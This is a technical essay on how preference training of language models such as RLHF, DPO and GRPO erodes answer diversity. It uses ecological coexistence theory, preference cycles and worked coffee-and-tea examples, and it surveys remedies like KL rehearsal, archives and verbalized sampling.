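MoDA gives varied answers only to someone who supplies roles, usually the developer of an application that requests several answers and shows them together. Other users get the model's standard mode, and may still get *To Kill a Mockingbird* when they ask for one book. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents this default as an advantage for factual questions, and reports the standard mode's accuracy but not its variety.

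Group-specific models raise the same issue. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for the point of view of a particular country, so someone has to select the country, and a tea drinker in a nation of coffee drinkers gains nothing from the selection. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes finer personalization, in which a small set of extra parameters adapts a shared model to each user. That can serve minorities well once the system has data on their tastes. A new user gets a default, which will favour the majority if it comes from pooled preferences. Users can also state a preference in the prompt, which works if training hasn't weakened the model's response to such requests.

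The system could instead draw a context at random whenever the user supplies none. If it chose the coffee drinkers' context 60% of the time and the tea drinkers' context 40% of the time, a bare request for a drink would produce both answers in those proportions, even if the model always gave the same answer within each context. Training couldn't change the proportions as long as it didn't optimize the part of the system that makes the draw. Springer and colleagues' model already works somewhat like this, with proportions that come from its pretraining text. For preferences, developers would have to decide which groups to include and how often to draw each one.

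## Preference cycles and training against the current model

Several types can also persist without separate niches if each loses to another. Suppose daisies displace buttercups, buttercups displace clover, and clover displaces daisies. No two of them can coexist as a pair, but each can invade a meadow full of the species it displaces. Ecologists call this intransitive competition. Hawlena (2022), in *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication*, classifies mechanisms that depend on the network of competitors separately, because they may work even when no two species differ in niche.

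Human preferences can form the same kind of cycle, and some training methods respond to it.

### Three groups of voters

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three drinks:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Coffee | Tea | Water |
| 2 | Tea | Water | Coffee |
| 3 | Water | Coffee | Tea |

Two-thirds of a group can prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds tea to water, and two-thirds water to coffee, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, and the circular majority preference is called a Condorcet cycle.

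A single reward can't represent this cycle, because coffee's reward would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than water's, and water's higher than coffee's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that scores of this kind require the preference differences around any three options to sum to zero. Here each difference is ln 2, so they sum to about 2.08. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model predicts that people divide evenly on every pair.

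A small difference in group size then determines which drink survives. If the groups are 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, coffee's fitted reward is 0.13 above tea's and 0.27 above water's. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy recommends coffee 75% of the time, tea 20% and water 5%. At β = 0.01 it recommends coffee almost every time, although 60% of people prefer water to coffee.

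### Scoring responses by win rate

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two responses, i and j, and estimates P(i ≻ j), the share of people who prefer i to j, so it can represent cycles. Training becomes a game in which two policies each generate a response, and the policy whose response is preferred wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

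Self-play methods look for this equilibrium by training a policy against its own responses. A response's fitness is its average win rate against the current policy:

$$w_i = \sum_j p_j\, P(i \succ j)$$

One response's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate is always 1/2, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A response's value now depends on the policy's other responses. With three equal groups, water wins two-thirds of the time against a policy that always recommends coffee, but one-third of the time against one that always recommends tea.

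### Why the shares go in circles

For the three equal groups, the growth rates per unit of probability are

$$\text{coffee: } \frac{p_{\text{tea}} - p_{\text{water}}}{6}, \qquad \text{tea: } \frac{p_{\text{water}} - p_{\text{coffee}}}{6}, \qquad \text{water: } \frac{p_{\text{coffee}} - p_{\text{tea}}}{6}$$

All three rates are zero when each drink has a third of the probability, which is the mixed equilibrium. The policy doesn't converge to it, because the three rates always sum to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant. A policy that starts with 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water has a product of 0.018, so it can never reach the even mixture, whose product is 0.037. Instead, water overtakes coffee, then tea overtakes water, then coffee overtakes tea, and each share keeps swinging between about 9% and 67%. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits also produce closed loops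 in this example, though of a different shape.

Real updates have a finite size, and each replicator-style update lowers the product slightly. The swings widen until one drink becomes too rare to sample. If that drink is tea, no remaining drink is preferred to water, so water displaces coffee as well.

A cycle among species can be more robust than a preference cycle. Three types in a cycle that follow the replicator equation coexist stably if the product of their three invasion growth rates is greater than the product of the three rates at which the losers decline. In the preference game these products are always equal, so a preference cycle on its own is on the border between recovery and loss. For example, water invades coffee at a rate of 1/6, and coffee declines in a population of water at the same rate, because both rates come from the same contest.

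Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mutation-bias learning* that the shares, averaged over time, do reach the equilibrium. That is little help to a developer who releases one version of a model. Keeping many past versions and sampling from all of them would work, but Munos and colleagues note that this would take a lot of memory.

### How regularization makes them settle

Adding a KL penalty to the game stops the policy from cycling indefinitely. If the reference model recommends all three drinks equally often, the penalty raises the product of the shares at every mixture except the even one, so the policy spirals in toward the even mixture. Near this equilibrium, a full circuit takes about 65 units of time. The distance from the equilibrium roughly halves with each circuit at β = 0.01, but shrinks by only 6% at β = 0.001.

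Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm for finding it, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model, giving most of the weight to the current policy.
2. Measure each response's win rate against this blend.
3. Start from the blend and raise the probability of each response according to its win rate.

After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. At β = 0.01, the same guarantee requires about 800,000. The bound assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response.

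Bauer and colleagues stabilize such games differently, by adding a mutation term, M(c_i − p_i), that pulls the shares toward a fixed distribution c. In the replicator equation, this term is identical to the forward KL penalty discussed earlier, with c as the reference model and M as β. They prove that in zero-sum games their learning algorithm converges to a point near the Nash equilibrium, but not exactly on it. They tested it on small games, not language models.

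The penalty stabilizes the mix of outputs in both cases, but a weak penalty is enough when preferences form a cycle. Lowering β magnifies any gap between outputs under a fixed reward, whereas in a cycle the win rates even out at the equilibrium and leave no gap to magnify. With groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, the shares in the cycle approach 40% coffee, 20% tea and 40% water as β shrinks, while reward training approaches 100% coffee.

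### A 60 to 40 majority still wins outright

Most disagreements are simpler than this. Suppose there are only two drinks and 60% of people prefer coffee. The difference in their win rates is

$$w_{\text{coffee}} - w_{\text{tea}} = (0.5\,p_{\text{coffee}} + 0.6\,p_{\text{tea}}) - (0.4\,p_{\text{coffee}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{tea}}) = 0.1$$

at every mixture, because the shares sum to one. With two responses, then, the dependence on what is common cancels out, and self-play behaves like training on a fixed reward gap of 0.1. Tea's invasion growth rate is −0.1 and coffee's is +0.1. A response always scores exactly 1/2 against copies of itself, so it pays no penalty for being common.

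With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, tea's share is 27%, compared with 1.7% under standard RLHF. This is an equalizing effect, because the gap is 0.1 when measured in win rates and 0.41 when measured in Bradley-Terry rewards. At β = 0.01, tea still almost disappears.

Adding a third option does not always preserve variety. In the earlier example, water was most people's second choice and beat both coffee and tea. Without a penalty, the game's only solution is to recommend water every time, although only 15 people in 100 rank it first.

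### When the solution is mixed

Liu and colleagues work out exactly when the game avoids this. If there are no ties and the penalty is negligible, the solution is mixed if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response in a majority vote. A mixed solution contains at least three responses.

A preference cycle does not guarantee that every response in it keeps some probability. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so it gets all the probability. A response in a cycle can also end up with no probability even when no response beats all the others. In another example, four responses form a cycle, and the solution gives a third of the probability to each of three and none to the fourth, although two-thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of those three.

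The summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues contains a small case of the first kind. They compared 14 policies, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The RLHF policy beat the self-play policy 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat one trained against an average of past policies 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time. These margins may be noise. In any case, one version of Nash-MD beat all 13 others, so a game among the 14 would have a single winner. The comparison did not measure how varied the summaries were.

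When there is an overall winner, the two kinds of training can differ in which response survives. Liu and colleagues imagine five labelers ranking three responses. Two labelers rank them A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C wins every majority vote, but A has the best average rank. Fully optimized RLHF always gives A, and the game always gives C.

### What a mixed solution preserves

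The shares in a mixed solution don't match how many people favour each response. With three responses in a cycle, each one's share is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. So in the 40-30-30 example, tea gets 20% and water 40%, although each is the first choice of 30% of people.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a cycle in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In pairwise comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Treating the margins as payoffs (a calculation that isn't in the paper) gives Hutchinson 62% of the probability, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, even though Resnick had the most first-choice votes and Manigo the fewest.

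Changing the payoff doesn't solve the problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that if each contest is scored by a function of P(i ≻ j), no smooth function can guarantee a unique solution whose shares match people's preferences, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes those preferences perfectly. Part of the difficulty is that aims differ, since voting theorists usually consider it a strength for a method to always select the overall winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the unpenalized solution partly because it does this.

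The game has one advantage over many rarity bonuses, which can reward a hundred phrasings of the same answer. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, exact duplicates don't affect the unpenalized solution, so a hundred identical recommendations of coffee would together get no more probability than one. Near-duplicates can still change the solution, however similar they are.

### How common cycles are

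Elections and polls provide the best evidence on how often an overall winner is missing. Todd and Volić checked four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Contests | With an overall winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |

The online polls were much smaller than the elections, so ties probably explain why some of them had no winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts ties separately. In its collection, 86% of contests had a strict winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. The share with a strict winner depended heavily on the kind of question, and was only 37% for rankings of cities.

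The theoretical estimates range more widely. When Liu and colleagues chose the proportions of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the results contained a cycle. They also prove that an overall winner becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of responses grows and the number of labelers stays fixed. But this theorem is weaker evidence about human disagreement than it seems, because it assumes that each response has a fixed strength and that labelers choose between pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, which has no cycles. Unless responses are exactly equal in strength, the cycles come from asking too few people, and a large enough panel would remove them.

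There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people's judgments of language-model responses form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a model that can represent cycles, but had to construct the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons, for example preferring one response for its honesty and the next for its helpfulness.

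Language models often judge outputs in place of people, and their preferences can also form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found fewer cycles in GPT-4o's judgments than in those of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such cycles to a model switching between several consistent rankings, much as the three groups of drinkers together produced a cycle. If developers trained a model with such a judge, the judge's inconsistencies could preserve variety that no group of people had asked for.

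Training on win rates alone is therefore likely to preserve several response types on only a minority of prompts. That minority would be around 1% if judgments of responses resemble votes in large elections, and only about a quarter, including ties, even if they resemble the online polls. Variety is most likely to survive on questions of taste with many strong contenders, like the rankings of cities. Developers could estimate the share of such prompts before training by asking the same few hundred people to rank the main types of response to a sample of open-ended prompts, then counting the prompts on which no type beats all the others.

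## Whether suppressed behaviours can return

An answer that a model has stopped giving may be dormant rather than lost, like daisy seeds in the soil of a meadow where no daisies are in bloom. A language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so no answer is strictly extinct. The practical question is whether anything in training or in use would bring the answer back.

### Too rare to reward

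Reward training learns only from the responses it samples. If tea has a probability of 0.001, it appears in a group of 16 responses about 1.6% of the time. If the same prompt is used eight times in training, tea has a 12% chance of appearing at least once. When tea isn't sampled, it gets no reward signal, and it loses share whenever training raises the probability of other responses.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) calls this stage "irreversible pruning" and finds that it begins when a response's probability falls well below one divided by the group size. "Irreversible" is slightly too strong, because a response that is better than the rest can still recover if it happens to be sampled. If only one response out of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9. But if all 16 earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so sampling the rare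 response does not make it more likely.

A larger group doesn't always protect rare answers better than a smaller one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often GRPO changes the policy without having sampled a given rare correct answer. If τ is the rare answer's probability, μ the probability of any correct answer and N the group size, the chance is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

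The first term is the chance that the group lacks the rare answer. The other two remove groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong, which cause no update. For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

Very small groups protect the rare answer because they often cause no update, and very large groups protect it because they sample it. Common group sizes lie in between. In an RLVR experiment on competition mathematics, groups of 8 gave better first-attempt accuracy than groups of 2 but a lower pass@256. Plyusov and colleagues therefore shrink the updates on prompts that the model already answers well. With groups of 8, this raised a Qwen model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. The method slows the loss of rare answers but doesn't reward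 answers that the model doesn't sample.

### Why the KL penalty's pull fades

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on tea, so the penalty should eventually restore it. Under ordinary gradient steps, however, the pull weakens as tea becomes rarer, even with no sampling error. For two drinks and a neutral reference model, adding the penalty to the earlier equation for ordinary gradient steps gives

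$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{tea}}}{p_{\text{coffee}}} = 2\,p_{\text{tea}}\,p_{\text{coffee}}\left(r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{coffee}} + \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{coffee}}}{p_{\text{tea}}}\right)$$

The logarithm grows without limit as tea disappears, but the factor p_tea shrinks much faster, so the product approaches zero. The replicator equation lacks this factor. The table shows how long tea's odds would take to double at their current rate of growth, with equal rewards and β = 0.1. The two columns use different units of time, so only the trend within each column matters.

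| Tea's share | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.5 | 76 |
| 0.01% | 0.75 | 3,800 |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | 250,000 |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a similar result for an entropy bonus. The policy always reaches its optimum, but the guaranteed speed is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. The paper also gives an example of how much a poor start can slow learning without a bonus. Three responses earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst begins with 94% of the probability. If the best begins with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

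### Immigration

Ecologists know many populations that persist because individuals keep arriving from elsewhere. In training, the arrivals can be answers from an earlier model. Imitating them adds a forward KL term, whose gradient with respect to a logit is

$$\beta\,(q_i - p_i)$$

As tea disappears, this approaches βq_tea instead of zero. For β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, tea's odds double in about 7 time units under the ordinary gradient, whether its share is 1% or one in a million. Tea still appears in training because the stored data contains it, even if the policy no longer produces it.

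DPH-RL, a method Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses such rehearsal on prompts the initial model had already mastered. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Bird, a set of database questions, and tested it on Bird and on Spider, which covers other databases. A program checked the answers, so the training was RLVR.

| Training | Bird, most probable answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
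| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL rehearsal on mastered prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon rehearsal on all prompts | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

On Bird itself, forward KL rehearsal did no better than the usual reverse KL penalty. It did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger on mathematics, which was not part of the training. The average mathematics score, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, was 60.4% for the original model, 52.4% after GRPO, 48.5% with the reverse KL penalty and 61.0% with rehearsal. Rehearsing a small share of the prompts can be enough, since pass@16 on Bird was still 73.5% when Li and colleagues rehearsed only 692 of the 8,958, with eight stored answers to each. Rehearsing every prompt preserved the most but made the model's most probable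 answer less accurate than under plain GRPO.

These experiments used rehearsal from the start of training, so they show that immigration can prevent a loss but don't show that it can reverse one. The stored answers also reflect how often the initial model used each approach. If that model used a drawing in 1% of its correct solutions, only about 1% of the stored answers would contain one. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF, which made its scores on standard language tests fall less, but they didn't measure variety.

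### Refuges

A refuge protects a species in a place its competitors can't reach. Quality-diversity algorithms, a family of evolutionary search methods, give behaviours a refuge by storing them in an archive. The best-known, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells. For a walking robot, each cell might represent a different pattern of using the legs. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

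1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Make a slightly altered copy.
3. Measure how well the copy performs and which cell it belongs to.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the cell's occupant.

Candidates compete only within a cell, so a fast gait that uses six legs can't displace a slower one that uses five. An archive of a chat model's answers with one cell per drink would likewise keep the best answer recommending tea, even if the model rarely gave it. But users get their answers from the model rather than the archive, so the model would have to be trained to recommend tea again.

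The following calculations are inferences from the equations for imitation and reward. Whether tea answers last after being restored depends on whether developers keep training on archived answers. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of archived coffee and tea answers moves the policy toward an even split. If developers then resume plain reward training, coffee's 0.41 reward advantage drives tea out again. If they keep imitating the archive with a weight of 0.05 while training on reward, tea settles at 5.7%. Ecologists call this a sink population, one that would die out without new arrivals.

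If archived answers were scored instead of imitated, tea would become even rarer, because an archived tea answer in a GRPO group with seven coffee answers would get an advantage of about −2.6. An equally good solution that was suppressed only because it started out less common is more likely to return. Under GRPO's winner-take-all dynamics, it would take over if retraining brought it back to 60% of the correct answers, but would be suppressed again if it came back to only 40%.

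Some algorithms can learn from stored behaviour without this competition. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each possible next step, and can learn these estimates from another model's attempts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the policy gradient, the basis of GRPO, by training a transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Under the policy gradient, the routes kept losing variety even after the model solved every training problem. Q-learning preserved variety at perfect accuracy, provided the reward checked each step. The transformer had only one layer, and developers rarely use Q-learning for language models.

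### The storage effect and changing rewards

Changing conditions can also rescue a rare species, through what ecologists call the storage effect. It has three conditions:

- Species respond differently to the same conditions.
- When a species is common, the conditions that suit it also bring it more competition.
- Competition does less harm in bad conditions than in good ones.

Suppose half the plants in a meadow die each year and seedlings fill the gaps. A daisy produces four times as many seedlings as a buttercup in wet years and a quarter as many in dry years. If daisies are rare, their number changes by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 in a wet year and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 in a dry year. Over one wet year and one dry year, they multiply by 1.56. Rare buttercups do equally well among daisies, so either species can increase when rare. If every plant died each year, the factors would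 be 4 and 0.25, and a rare species would end the two years at its original number.

According to *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022), species coexist because one that becomes rare meets less competition in the conditions that favour it, not because they can survive bad years. Higher survival can even weaken the storage effect. If only a tenth of the plants died each year, the daisies would multiply by 1.20 instead of 1.56. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* also finds that, for most species, more buffering against bad conditions means a smaller storage effect.

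Whether fluctuations promote coexistence also depends on what fluctuates. Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* that, for annual plants, fluctuating germination rates promote coexistence but fluctuating seed yields do not. Germination determines how many plants compete that year, whereas plants set seed after most of the competition is over.

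Developers might hope for a similar benefit from alternating between two reward functions, one that favours coffee and one that favours tea. Under the replicator equation, this isn't enough. Adding up the changes in the log-ratio over a period T gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tea}}(T)}{p_{\text{coffee}}(T)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{tea}}(0)}{p_{\text{coffee}}(0)} + \int_0^T \big(r_{\text{tea}}(t) - r_{\text{coffee}}(t)\big)\,dt$$

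When rewards vary over time, only the average difference between them matters. If tea's reward is 1 higher than coffee's for one unit of time and 1.2 lower for the next, tea's odds fall by 18% in every cycle, just as they would if coffee's reward were always 0.1 higher. If the two differences are equal in size, tea's odds end each cycle where they began. With two responses, only the average matters under the ordinary gradient too, because the extra factor in its equation depends only on the current shares.

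The third condition is missing because a type's growth rate is its reward minus the average reward, so competition does the same harm in good and bad phases, as in the meadow where every plant dies each year. Developers could supply it by keeping part of the old policy after each phase. Suppose the phases multiply tea's odds by 4 and by 0.25, and after each one developers fine-tune the model on answers drawn half from the policy before the phase and half from the policy after it. The frequency of a rare tea answer is then multiplied by 2.5 and 0.625, as the daisies' was. Averaging the two models' logits wouldn't work, because the changes in log-odds would both be halved and still cancel. This proposal follows from the equations, but no experiment described here tests it.

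### Answers that return when someone asks for several

The most direct evidence that lost answers are dormant comes from changing only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model typically answers a request for one joke with the most stereotyped joke, but answers a request for a distribution with a range of jokes like that in the pretraining text.

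One test of verbalized sampling asked the released versions of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. The base model's embedding spread was 45.4%. With direct requests, the spread fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30%, or 66.8% of the base level. Much of the variety that seemed lost after DPO was therefore still available. Across several commercial and open models, verbalized sampling increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. More capable models gained more, while smaller models lost some quality.

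The probabilities stated in verbalized sampling may add little variety. When people rated how much the jokes in a pair differed, from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for every answer, on questions with many valid ones. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 87.2% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 92.8% without it. A small Llama model covered 93.8% with it and 92.4% without it. These results don't weaken the evidence for dormancy, because a plain list also recovers answers that a single request doesn't.

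Each answer in a list can avoid repeating the earlier ones, so a list that includes tea shows that the model can produce tea, not that someone who asks for one drink will ever get it. The lists also contained jokes, stories and facts such as the names of US states. It is less clear whether asking for a list would recover opinions that raters had disliked.

### Losing the default before losing the ability

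*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which the model rarely expresses a view unless someone asks for it, from steerability loss, in which the model fails to express the view even when told to.

One study used everyday dilemmas in which each of two actions fits one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. It trained models from the GPT, Llama and Gemma families toward one side, then tested them on new dilemmas. Supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side by default on nearly all the new dilemmas early in the first pass through the data. At first they could usually still take the other side when instructed to, and this ability declined more gradually. DPO and RLHF also shifted the default and reduced steerability, and weaker regularization made the loss of steerability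 worse. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action from two options could still argue for it in their own words, but that ability also declined with further training.

When the models failed, it was usually because they could no longer identify which action matched the requested view, and seldom because they refused. Dierking and colleagues therefore took the final Llama models, whose steerability was near zero, and trained them only to recognize which action fitted which view. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability exceeded 90% on new dilemmas, while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, so some of the gain may come from similar wording. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had blocked access to the opposing view more than it had erased it.

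The training data in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixed judgments of real raters, but the result still shows why default answers alone are a poor measure of what a model has lost. A model that recommends coffee by default may still recommend tea when the prompt mentions a dislike of coffee. In that case, such prompts act as a seed bank, preserving a behaviour that has disappeared from the default answers. Because prompts share parameters, continued training can destroy the seed bank too.

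Restoring steerability leaves the default unchanged, so Dierking and colleagues propose a separate remedy for that. Developers choose a target mix of views, and training penalizes the distance between this mix and the one in the model's answers. The best policy then gives view s a share proportional to

$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\; q(s)^{a}$$

where p_RLHF is its share under ordinary RLHF, q its target share, and a a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the strength of the penalty. If RLHF would leave tea at 1% and the target is 40%, tea gets 7.6% at a = 0.5 and 30% at a = 0.9. In preliminary tests, the method moved a Llama model's mix of views closer to the target. It learns from sampled answers, however, so it too would struggle to restore a view that none of the samples express.

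### Returning and staying

Fine-tuning on varied data can make a model's default answers varied again. In survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers brought the models close to the human level of variety, even though it changed only a small set of added parameters. The researchers also prove that the chance of two answers matching differs between the model and people by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most ten percentage points.

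Quick recovery doesn't prove that the answers were dormant, since a model might learn them just as quickly from scratch. A fairer test would count how many examples the collapsed model needs to recover the behaviour, and how many a model that had never produced it needs to learn it. Researchers could then resume the original preference training to see whether the recovery lasts, because a prompt or a round of fine-tuning can bring tea back without changing a reward that favours coffee.

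The choice of remedy also depends on knowing what has disappeared. Someone who knows that tea is missing can ask for it, store examples of it or train the model to recognize it. An answer that nobody remembers is harder to recover from the final model, so developers who want to be able to recover such answers need to keep the earlier model as well.
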